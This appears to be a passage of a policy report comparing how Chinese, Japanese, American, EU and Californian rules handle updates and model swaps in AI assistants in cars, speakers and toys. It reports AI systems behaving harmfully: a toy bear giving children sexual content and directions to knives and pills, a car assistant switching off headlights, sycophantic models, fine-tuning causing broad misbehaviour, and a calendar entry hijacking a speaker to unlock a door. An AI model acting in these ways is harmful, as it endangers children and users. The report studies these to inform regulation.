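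The draft also covers assistants through its testing requirements. Carmakers must test smart-cabin software in real vehicles, under routine and extreme conditions, and keep the documents for at least six years, according to Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026). They must also check smart-cockpit systems themselves instead of relying on a supplier's report, according to Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars*. This would be awkward for a carmaker that buys its assistant from a developer and tests little beyond the connection.

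All this testing takes place before the government admits a model for sale. From January 2027, new applications would have to include 51 additional technical parameters on innovative designs. If MIIT made these main technical parameters, a later update that changed one would need a product change permit under the February 2025 notice, but it is unclear from the accounts of the draft whether MIIT would do so. China Daily's *Draft regulations for enhancing auto reliability* (2026), which includes comments by an industry researcher and a lawyer, advises carmakers not to use OTA updates as a substitute for testing before launch. That is sensible, but an assistant that passes every test at launch can still change soon afterward.

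Regulators also need standards to measure an assistant against. In August 2026, nine carmakers recalled more than 4.27 million vehicles because their interior emergency door handles were too hard to see. Zhu Yifang, an engineer at the China Automotive Strategy and Policy Research Center, told 人民日报海外版 that the recall became possible only after the January standard set requirements for the handles' visibility. No mandatory standard yet limits how often an assistant may confuse one lamp with another. The closest attempt is *车载智能座舱大模型交互意图理解与执行能力测试评价方法* (2025), a method drafted by China's society of automotive engineers (中国汽车工程学会) for testing how well large models in cars understand requests and carry them out. It is a group standard, so companies don't have to follow it.

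### China's internet regulator: what the assistant may say

An assistant offered to the public in China also comes under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Developers file their own models. A company that builds a product on a model that another developer has filed can use a lighter procedure, called registration, with the CAC's local branch.

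On 11 November 2025, local branches registered the first three assistants from foreign carmakers. Mercedes-Benz's Virtual Assistant controls navigation and cabin functions in the electric CLA, and Volvo's XiaoWo works in the car, in Volvo's app and on WeChat. Tesla's xBot is not for use in a car and answers customers' questions in the Tesla app. Regulators said the three services met requirements on safety, data handling and content, according to Pandaily's *China Approves First Foreign Auto AI Assistants* (2025). Pandaily calls the registration approval, but analysts cited by All About Industries caution that it is not final permission to enter the market.

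TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, lists 31 safety risks, most of them about content, such as subversion, discrimination and the disclosure of personal data. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. One of the risks is inaccurate content in services with high safety needs, such as automatic control. But the test grades the text that a model produces, so a model could pass and still send the wrong command to a lamp.

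The lights update therefore matters little to the CAC, but the September model swap might bring the provider back to it. The published rules point to three different duties:

- Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, to which the generative AI rules refer, a provider must update its filing within ten working days if the filed information changes.
- Under TC260-003, a provider must repeat its own security assessment after an "important" model update, a word that the document does not define.
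- Under a CAC announcement of 2024, a product must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

Mercedes-Benz's assistant is based on a ByteDance model, All About Industries reports. If the company replaced that model with one from DeepSeek, the displayed name and number would be wrong, and it would probably need a new registration or an amendment. If ByteDance put a new version of its model on the server under the same filing, the company would mostly decide for itself whether the update was important. None of these rules defines how much behavior may change before a provider must register again. The Mercedes-Benz assistant reportedly becomes "smarter the more it is used", so its behavior may change without any event that the company would think to report.

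The CAC's procedure still covers harmful content, which vehicle regulators elsewhere ignore. For example, an assistant that makes sexual remarks to children would fail a content test in China before release, if the test questions covered the persona that makes those remarks.

### Japan: permission for some modifications

Japan applies Regulation No. 156 and also addresses the problem Zastrow raised about updating cars already on the road. In 2019 its parliament added Article 99-3 to the Road Transport Vehicle Act. Since November 2020, a company has needed the transport minister's permission to modify a car in certain ways by changing its software. The law calls these changes specified modifications. The requirement applies whether the company makes the change itself over a network or supplies the software for others to install.

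To get permission, the applicant must show that it has the organization and procedures to manage updates safely, much as in a SUMS audit. The modified car must also meet Japan's safety standards, and a government testing organization examines the technical evidence.

Article 99-3 covers a change to software built into the car's equipment if unsuitable software could stop the car from meeting the safety standards. A carmaker therefore can't avoid the Japanese requirement merely by showing that its update works. Under Regulation No. 156, by contrast, the carmaker asks whether the actual update affects an approved system.

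An update that lets the assistant open the glove box would not need permission, because no version of it could break a safety standard. The lights update seems to need permission if the assistant's software can affect the automatic headlights. Japan has required these on new passenger car models since April 2020 and on models already in production since October 2021. They must come on in the dark, and the driver must not be able to switch them off while the car is moving. An update that let the assistant switch them off while the car was moving at night would put the car in breach.

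The carmaker has a good counterargument if the lighting controller contains an interlock that blocks every request to turn off the headlights of a moving car. No fault in the assistant can then cause a breach, so the carmaker can claim that only changes to the controller need permission. That would be a reasonable result, since it rewards the safer design. But lawmakers wrote Article 99-3 with automated driving in mind, and how it applies to an assistant depends on the ministry's detailed rules and on how officials read them.

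The September model swap is easier to classify because the law refers to software built into the car's equipment, and this model runs on a server. The provision on suppliers doesn't seem to cover the swap either, since the developer sends the car an answer, not a program for modifying it. If the carmaker has an interlock, the headlights stay on. Otherwise, the minister may have approved the lights update based on tests with a model that no longer operates the lights.

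### Before release and after harm

| | Lights update, before release | Model swap, before release | How the regulator could learn of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No review. The carmaker decides | No review | Complaints, investigations and the manufacturer's own defect report |
| China | Carmaker files the update, and needs a permit if a main parameter changes | Vehicle regulators: probably nothing. CAC: perhaps a changed registration, or a self-assessment that stays with the provider | Recall investigations and complaints. Fast crash reports only if driver assistance was on |
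| Japan | Ministerial permission if bad software could break a safety standard | Probably nothing | Complaints, defect reports and recalls |

A company selling the same car in all three countries would have to file the March update in China, might have to seek permission in Japan, and could release it in the United States the same day. Japan's process is the most demanding for the headlights, because officials examine evidence about the modified car. China's process covers more updates, but most require only a notification, and the usefulness of a filing depends on how well the carmaker describes the update.

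The September swap could reach drivers in all three countries overnight. American defect law is probably best placed to deal with it afterwards, because NHTSA doesn't have to show that anyone installed an update. But NHTSA needs a pattern of failures first. If the new model turns off the headlights once in a million requests, and four million cars each receive one such request a day, about four cars will lose their headlights every day. Those drivers would be spread across the country, most would get their lights back without a crash, and few would think to report it to a regulator.

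The faster reporting channels would not pick up the crashes that did happen either. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes promptly, but like the Chinese notice, the order concerns driver assistance and automated driving. The Z20 crash became public through dashcam video and an executive's apology on social media.

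## Do AI laws treat a change in behavior as a new product?

Vehicle rules apply to software installed in the car, so they mostly do not cover changes made on a server. Because laws written for AI cover a system wherever it runs, they could require a new assessment whenever an assistant changes enough. The European Union's AI Act and two recent California laws do impose duties for certain changes, but few of those duties apply to an ordinary assistant in a car.

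Two changes can serve as test cases. In the prompt edit, someone deletes the instruction telling the assistant to ask which light the driver means. In the model swap, the developer replaces the model on its server with one that picks the wrong light more often.

### The AI Act's exception for vehicles

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few uses of AI and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and light duties on some others. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The amendments took effect three days after their publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

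Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants and recognizing emotions.

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Section A includes the laws on toys, radio equipment and medical devices, and the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in those products. Section B includes the two main EU regulations on vehicle approval. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk safety components in Section B products from nearly the whole Act. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed vehicle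 rules. In February, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) found that no such rules existed, and the preamble to the July amendments gives their timing only as "in due course".

The exception in Article 2(2) has an odd effect on assistants, though it makes sense to leave steering and braking to the authorities that already test them. It covers only high-risk systems, so an assistant that isn't high-risk stays under the AI Act, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explained for AI that vehicle law doesn't regulate, and is subject to the Act's light duties. If the same assistant became a safety component, a literal reading of Article 2(2) would remove even the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI.

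### When an assistant is a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a part of a product is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Carmakers don't market voice assistants as safety devices, so whether one qualifies usually depends on whether its failure would endanger people or property.

The July amendments added Article 6(1a), which excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, convenience and similar purposes. ERTICO, a European partnership on intelligent transport, describes this as an exclusion for systems that only provide convenience or general assistance. That description is correct but incomplete, because Article 6(1b) removes the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

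An assistant that only finds restaurants is clearly excluded, but one that can turn off the headlights of a moving car, as the voice system in the Lynk & Co Z20 did, seems to fall under Article 6(1b). If the lighting controller has an interlock that rejects the command, the assistant's mistake endangers nobody and the exclusion should apply. Engineers use similar reasoning to rate an assistant QM, but their rating doesn't settle the legal question. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines give "safety component" its own meaning under the AI Act, separate from its meaning in other EU product laws.

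The preamble to the July amendments lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. A carmaker would therefore have a weak argument if it said that nothing broke, so a language model that picks the wrong lamp hasn't malfunctioned. Winning that argument would matter little for now, because the product-based rules apply only from 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives the same date for the new exclusion.

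The use-based rules could affect an assistant sooner. An OTA update might let it detect stress in the driver's voice and play calmer music. The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the sound of a voice. From 2 December 2027, the assistant would probably be high-risk under Annex III, unless the carmaker could show that it posed no significant risk. The exception in Article 2(2) would not apply, because it covers only systems that are high-risk through a product. The update could therefore bring more direct duties under the Act than one that let the assistant control the headlights.

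### Substantial modification

For high-risk systems, the Act has a rule about change that fits AI much better than the idea of an update package. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that meets both of these conditions:

- The provider, meaning the company that offers the system under its own name, did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the high-risk requirements.
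- The change affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count if the provider settled them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. American regulators accept similar plans for changes to medical devices.

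This definition does not depend on where the software runs. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) applies it to a tool that screens job applicants. If the vendor replaces the underlying model and the tool's accuracy changes significantly, this may be a substantial modification, depending on whether the vendor planned for it in the initial assessment. In a second example, the employer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes no code or training data but may change the risks. Schnurr also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that describes its planned changes loosely enough may seldom need a new assessment. The think tank CERRE published the paper after input from Apple and Microsoft, among others.

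Both of our test cases could meet the definition for the stress-detecting assistant. A model swap would count if the carmaker hadn't planned it and the new model recognized stress less accurately than the requirements allow. A prompt edit would count if the deleted sentence was a safeguard the carmaker had relied on in its assessment.

Schnurr points out that general-purpose AI systems and others that aren't high-risk never had a conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a changed version with. A company can replace an ordinary assistant's model, persona and all its instructions without making a substantial modification in the legal sense. Only a new high-risk purpose, such as detecting stress, would bring the assistant under these rules.

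Even for high-risk systems, comparing a product with its own earlier version can miss an update's effects on other products. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update improves the scores for elderly patients, but the alarm system was tested on the old scores and may now perform worse, although it has not changed. A carmaker could have the same problem if it tuned its filter to the wording of one model's answers and the developer then changed the model.

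Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems released before the rules start, until they undergo "significant changes" in their design. The preamble to the original Act equates these with substantial modifications. That test would be hard to apply to a stress-detecting assistant released in November 2027, because there would be no initial conformity assessment to measure the change against. Its maker would also have a good reason to call every later update minor.

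### Telling people that they are talking to AI

One duty does apply to ordinary assistants. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list voice assistants among the systems covered.

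An adult who says "Hey Google" may well find it obvious that they are talking to an AI, but a child in the back seat talking to a humorous persona may not. The guidelines call for notices that children can understand if the system may interact with them. The Commission also expects providers to keep people informed throughout the system's life. If an assistant identifies itself as AI only because the system prompt instructs it to, deleting that instruction could put the provider in breach within minutes.

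However, the provider satisfies this duty once people know that they are talking to an AI. The provider doesn't have to tell them that it is a different AI from last week's. So neither deleting the question about lamps nor replacing the model creates a new duty under Article 50(1).

The guidelines treat a changed system as new in one situation, when a company modifies another provider's generative AI system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The company then becomes the provider of the new system. This would apply to a carmaker that retrains a developer's assistant and gives it the carmaker's brand. If the developer did the same retraining and kept its own brand, there would be no new provider, although drivers would hear the same difference.

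Under Article 75(1), the Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, unless the system relates to an Annex I product such as a car. Google's Gemini could therefore come under the AI Office as a phone app and under a national authority when it is built into a car.

### The duties of the model's developer

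The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the products that contain them. These models can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build on them. Article 53 requires their developers to keep technical documentation, including test results, up to date and to give it to authorities on request. Developers must also give companies that build on the model current information about what it can and can't do. Developers of freely released open models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale.

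Article 53 could help a carmaker whose own assistant runs on an outside developer's model, because it entitles the carmaker to information about the new model when the developer replaces the old one. But it sets no notice period and doesn't require the developer to test how well the model distinguishes one lamp from another.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model with hostile inputs, and assess and reduce the risks.

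In the EU, whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changed it. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, any training a developer adds after the main training run belongs to the same model, so the developer updates the existing documentation. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

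That threshold has little to do with behavior. Suppose a developer trained a model on 18 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and a car supplier fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. For the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens:

- one third of the original training: 6 trillion tokens
- the supplier's fine-tuning: 6,000 × 500 = 3 million tokens

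The supplier is below the threshold by a factor of two million. Yet Betley and colleagues caused broad misbehavior in GPT-4o with the same number of examples as the supplier used. The Commission chose a high threshold for a reasonable purpose, to spare thousands of small companies from documenting models they barely changed.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers comes closer to a test of behavior. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to update their risk report when a change materially undermines their reasons for accepting a model's systemic risks. If the change is deliberate, they must update the report before releasing it. Such changes can include further training or giving the model new tools. But the systemic risks are on the scale of large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, so more frequent errors with headlights would not lead to an updated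 report.

### California's frontier model law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The quoted phrase seems to fit changes in behavior delivered by update. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

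The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Companies therefore write their own definitions, but the state's attorney general and the public can compare those definitions with what the companies do. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

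Swapping in a new frontier model requires a report, but swapping in one that the developer has already deployed elsewhere doesn't, even if it is new to the car. Models small enough to run on a car's chip will normally fall below the threshold. A prompt edit probably requires nothing, because the law concerns the model, not the instructions around it.

A driver would learn little from the report in any case. It must cover basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangerous capabilities. The risk of a faulty assistant causing one crash a week would not meet this definition.

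### When an assistant becomes a companion

Another California law, SB 243, depends much more on what an assistant does. It took effect in January 2026 and regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also send reminders at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

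The law doesn't count a stand-alone speaker with a voice-activated assistant as a companion chatbot, as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship across interactions or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses. A carmaker would struggle to use this exclusion, because a car probably isn't a stand-alone speaker. It would have to show that its assistant doesn't meet the general definition of a companion chatbot, or that people use it only for purposes such as technical assistance. GM could argue this for an assistant that opens the charge port and explains warning lights, but Tesla would find it much harder to do so for Grok's personas.

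A change in behavior can therefore move a product into or out of this law's scope. If a speaker's maker adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to be a warm friend who remembers the user's troubles, the speaker could immediately lose its exclusion. A model swap could unintentionally have the same effect if the new model is as sycophantic as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. SB 243 doesn't require the maker to check for this after a change, and the maker may not learn that it runs a companion chatbot until somebody sues.

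The law also might not have covered an incident like the one Farah Nasser described in her family's Tesla. The stricter duties apply when the operator knows that the user is a minor, but the account in a car usually belongs to a parent.

New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Most car assistants don't do all three today, but some are starting to remember past conversations, and a system prompt could add the other two behaviors.

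| Law | Prompt edit: deleting the question about lamps | Model swap on the server |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Nothing for an ordinary assistant. For a high-risk one, a new assessment if the edit was unplanned and affects compliance | The same test |
| AI Act, notice that it is AI | No new duty | No new duty, if the notice still works |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Normally nothing | The developer updates its documentation, and sometimes its risk assessment |
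| SB 53 | Probably nothing | A public report if the frontier model is new or substantially modified |
| SB 243 | Nothing | New duties only if the assistant now behaves like a companion |

### Permitted changes that users still need to know about

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that legal triggers of this kind will miss important changes even when they work as intended. Update opacity, a term from Hatherley's earlier work, means that a person cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. People learn from experience when to rely on a system. After an update, they may keep relying on it as before, although their experience is of the old version.

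Ferrario and Hatherley point out that retraining, new settings or a redesigned interface can stay within the original assessment and still alter how people should use the system. In a simple example, they divide accuracy into three levels, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.90. A system that fell from 0.99 to 0.91 would stay in the top level and need no reassessment. But anyone who had stopped checking its answers would need to know that its error rate had risen from 1% to 9%.

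One proposal would set disclosure thresholds inside each level, so that a company tells users about a permitted change once it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. Companies would not announce every update, because users would stop reading the notices. What companies tell users would depend on the users' role and how much time they have, since a clinician in an emergency or someone driving at 100 km/h can't read release notes.

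The paper makes a conceptual argument, illustrated with a medical example. It doesn't test whether such notices lead people to rely on a system more appropriately, and it leaves the choice of thresholds to each case. It also starts from high-risk systems, whose providers have already had to define correct functioning and choose how to measure it. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that other companies could adopt the AI Act's approach voluntarily. A carmaker that did so would have to decide what its assistant should get right, and how often, before it could tell drivers that an update had made the assistant worse.

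## What rules cover household devices, and who is liable after an update?

No authority approves a smart speaker, a talking toy or a watch before sale the way one approves a car. The maker usually assesses the product, so a later update has no approval to invalidate. The legal questions are whether the product is still safe, whether the customer has to accept the change, and who pays if someone gets hurt. Answering them requires knowing what changed, which can be difficult to establish, as the history of one teddy bear shows.

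### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a microphone and speaker inside, made by the Singapore company FoloToy. In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought it along with three other AI toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bear ran OpenAI's GPT-4o by default and that owners could choose other models on a website. With GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations of up to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and introduced new ones itself. When the researchers switched it to Mistral Large, a French model, it explained step by step how to light a match.

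In short conversations about mature topics, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject. A parent who tried the bear for five minutes could easily have missed its worst responses.

PIRG published its results on 13 November 2025. FoloToy suspended sales of all its products, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. FoloToy resumed sales later that month after an internal safety audit that it said took one week. Combs (2025) confirms in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* that FoloToy changed the toy after the audit. The company said it had deployed new safety rules "through our cloud-based system", so the bears it had already sold probably changed too.

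It is much less clear which model the bear ran afterwards. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of GPT-5.1 on the owners' menu but could not determine which was the default. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Coze is a tool for building chatbots, not a model, so both accounts may be correct.

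In March 2026 PIRG found that FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, gives three possible explanations: the claim was false, FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, or it was using a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

PIRG tested the bear again for its November 2026 report. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) reports that the researchers found FoloToy had fixed the earlier problems, but that it was now less clear which model was behind the conversations. Outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from the model, the filters or the instructions, so they can't tell which future change would undo it. The toys' answers also vary, as Murray and colleagues note, so a good retest is only a sample of what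 the bear may say.

Other AI toys have had problems like Kumma's. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found 27% of outputs inappropriate for children in tests of three other toys. Two of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on. Belsky's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then removed the toys PIRG had flagged.

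Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that in December Amazon began pulling many more AI toys and announced strict checks on new ones. Shops can evidently act quickly, but a check before sale has the same weakness as type approval. Pendley, a trial lawyer, points out that a toy bear bought in November could be a substantially different product by February.

### Four EU laws and what they require after an update

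| Law | Applies | Main concern | Could it cover a model swap on a server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Since 13 December 2024 | Safety of consumer products | Yes, if the swap affects safety |
| Toy Safety Regulation | From 1 August 2030 | Safety of toys, including mental health | Yes, if the toy no longer meets the rules |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mostly from 11 December 2027 | Protection against attacks | Sometimes, if the swap affects security |
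| Digital Content Directive | Since 1 January 2022 | Contracts for digital services | Yes, for a separate subscription |

**The General Product Safety Regulation** covers consumer product risks that more specific EU safety law doesn't address. Companies may sell only safe products, and the factors Article 6 lists for judging safety include a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" and the effect of items outside the product that determine how it works. A language model on a server fits the second description well, so the regulation doesn't depend on a package being installed, as UN Regulation No. 156 does.

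Under Article 13, a company other than the manufacturer takes on the manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies a product, "by physical or digital means". The change must affect safety and meet three conditions:

- the original risk assessment did not foresee it
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or raises the level of risk
- the consumer did not make it, or have it made, for their own use

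A developer that swaps the model behind someone else's speaker could meet all three conditions. But as with the AI Act's rule on substantial modification, much depends on how broadly the maker wrote its first assessment. If the maker foresaw there that "the model may change", the developer has a good defense. The last condition is harder to apply to Kumma, because the owner can select Mistral Large. The better view is that this choice doesn't modify the bear, although it arguably does, because FoloToy built the menu and should have assessed every model on it.

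Article 13 does not apply when the maker changes its own product, but the maker's ordinary duties continue. It must keep its technical documentation up to date, correct or recall a product that it believes is dangerous, warn consumers, and report serious accidents to the authorities. It does not have to show anyone new test results before it releases an update.

**The Toy Safety Regulation** will replace a 2009 directive that deals mostly with physical, chemical and electrical hazards. Under the new regulation, toys must not endanger children's mental health, and makers of digitally connected toys must consider this in their safety assessments. Kumma's sexual conversations would be hard to defend under that test. However, the maker does the assessment before the toy goes on the market, and an update doesn't automatically require a new one. A maker that later has reason to think its toy breaks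 the rules must still correct it. Each toy will also have a digital passport, a web record that identifies the toy and the rules it meets, but not the language model it uses. Until August 2030, the general regulation has to cover the risks that the old directive leaves out.

**The Cyber Resilience Act** defines a substantial modification much as the AI Act does, but its requirements concern security and it makes no exception for changes that the maker planned in advance. As under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

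Suppose a speaker's new model is easier to fool, so that a malicious calendar entry can make it unlock the front door. That is a security failure, and replacing the model could count as a substantial modification under the Act. If the new model merely gives worse advice about medicines, little in the Act applies. The Act covers processing on servers only if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker designed the software or is responsible for it. It may therefore not cover a model that the maker rents from an outside developer.

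The Act lists internet-connected talking toys and general-purpose home assistants as "important" products, which means a maker can do its own assessment only if it follows recognized standards. Products sold before 11 December 2027 come under the main requirements only if a company substantially modifies them later. But the duty to report actively exploited weaknesses has applied to older products too since September 2026. The Act excludes vehicles covered by EU type approval, which have their own cybersecurity rules.

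**The Digital Content Directive** lets customers end their contract over some changes to a digital service. Under Article 19, a company that supplies a service over time may change it beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The company must make the change at no extra cost and inform the customer clearly. If the change harms the customer's access or use by more than a minor amount, the customer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version and it still works as promised. Offering the old version of an assistant that runs on a server would mean continuing to run the old model for customers who want it.

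But the directive excludes digital services that come with a device under the same sales contract. A separate directive on the sale of goods covers those and has no equivalent of Article 19. FoloToy was introducing a subscription for $4.90 a month in 2025. A European parent who paid for it could probably cancel if a model change made the bear worse, but could not use Article 19 to return the bear. To return it, the parent would have to show that the bear no longer matched the contract or what buyers can reasonably expect.

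### Liability for updates under the new EU directive

Compensation for injuries falls under the Product Liability Directive, not these four laws. EU countries must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products, including cars, placed on the market or put into service after that date. Liability is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

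The old directive, from 1985, did not clearly cover software. It also let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the manufacturer first put the product on the market. This would often have been a strong defense after a server-side change.

The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Article 11 removes the old defense when the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The same applies if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety. "Control" includes changes by another company that the manufacturer authorizes or consents to, so a speaker maker can't escape liability just because the developer replaced the model.

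### A speaker that gives dangerous advice

Suppose Marta, who lives in Lisbon, buys a newly imported smart speaker in March 2027. An American company makes it and rents the language model from a developer. In September the developer replaces the model on its server. Marta asks whether she can add bleach to an acidic limescale remover. The old model warned people that this releases poisonous chlorine gas, but the new one tells her to go ahead. She breathes the gas and spends two nights in the hospital.

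Marta has to prove three things: that she suffered damage, that the speaker was defective, and that the defect caused the damage.

Hospital records make the damage easy to prove. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which matters for toys. A family shocked by a toy's remark would have no claim without a diagnosed injury.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale. When the manufacturer keeps control of the product, courts also consider its safety until that control ends. Marta therefore has to show that the speaker was unsafe when she used it, not that the September model was worse than the one before it. Evidence that the old model gave a warning would still help her, because it would show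 that a safer answer was possible.

The speaker maker's best argument is that Marta was hurt by information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was separate from the printed paper. The preamble to the new directive keeps this distinction and states that information is not a product.

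Marta can reply that the speaker's software generated the answer, rather than a person writing it in advance, and that the speaker is meant to answer questions. This seems the stronger position, since an AI system is a product under the directive and the fault lies in how the system works. But no court has decided this question under the new rules, and a claim about a wrongly unlocked door would be less risky than one about bad advice.

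To prove causation, Marta needs evidence of what the speaker told her. Under the directive, if she presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold, such as the conversation log and the model version. If a company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Marta shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. The outcome is less certain if the company never kept a log or deleted it, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at its disposal".

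Marta can sue several companies:

- the speaker maker, as manufacturer of the whole product
- the developer, as manufacturer of a defective component, because the maker agreed to connect the model to the speaker
- the importer or the maker's authorized representative in the EU, because the maker is American

Each liable company owes Marta the full amount, and the companies can settle their shares among themselves afterwards. The contract for the speaker can't exclude this liability. The court may reduce the award if she ignored a clear warning on the bleach bottle.

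If there is no importer or representative, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. So can a retailer that fails to identify its supplier within a month, and in some cases an online marketplace. These fallbacks matter for cheap toys. As Stan reported in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (2026), the BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds and nobody could find out who made it.

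The outcome could depend on when the company first supplied Marta's speaker to the EU market, because identical speakers supplied on different dates could fall under different laws. If the company supplied hers before 9 December 2026, the 1985 directive applies in principle, even if the speaker then sat in a shop until March. Marta could argue that the September model is new software, or that the swap made the speaker a new product, but courts have not yet settled this.

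### The same directive applied to cars

A driver hurt after an assistant switches off the headlights has an easier case than Marta, because the harm comes from an action rather than advice. The carmaker is liable even if a developer's model swap caused the error, as long as the carmaker authorized or consented to such changes. A carmaker that builds Gemini into its cars and leaves the update schedule to Google has probably consented.

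The carmaker may not be liable for an assistant running on the driver's phone. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connected service merely by making the connection technically possible. An injured driver might therefore have to sue the assistant's developer instead. The directive covers injuries and damage to other private property, but not damage to the defective car itself.

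An interlock on the headlights protects the carmaker as well as the driver. If an update makes the assistant's model worse, the interlock keeps it from doing damage with the headlights, so nobody has a claim.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses product safety regulations from 2005, which require consumer products to be safe but don't mention learning functions or digital modifications. Northern Ireland applies the EU's general product safety regulation. A 2025 Act lets British ministers write new product rules that cover software. Separate security rules, in force since 2024, ban universal default passwords and make manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates.

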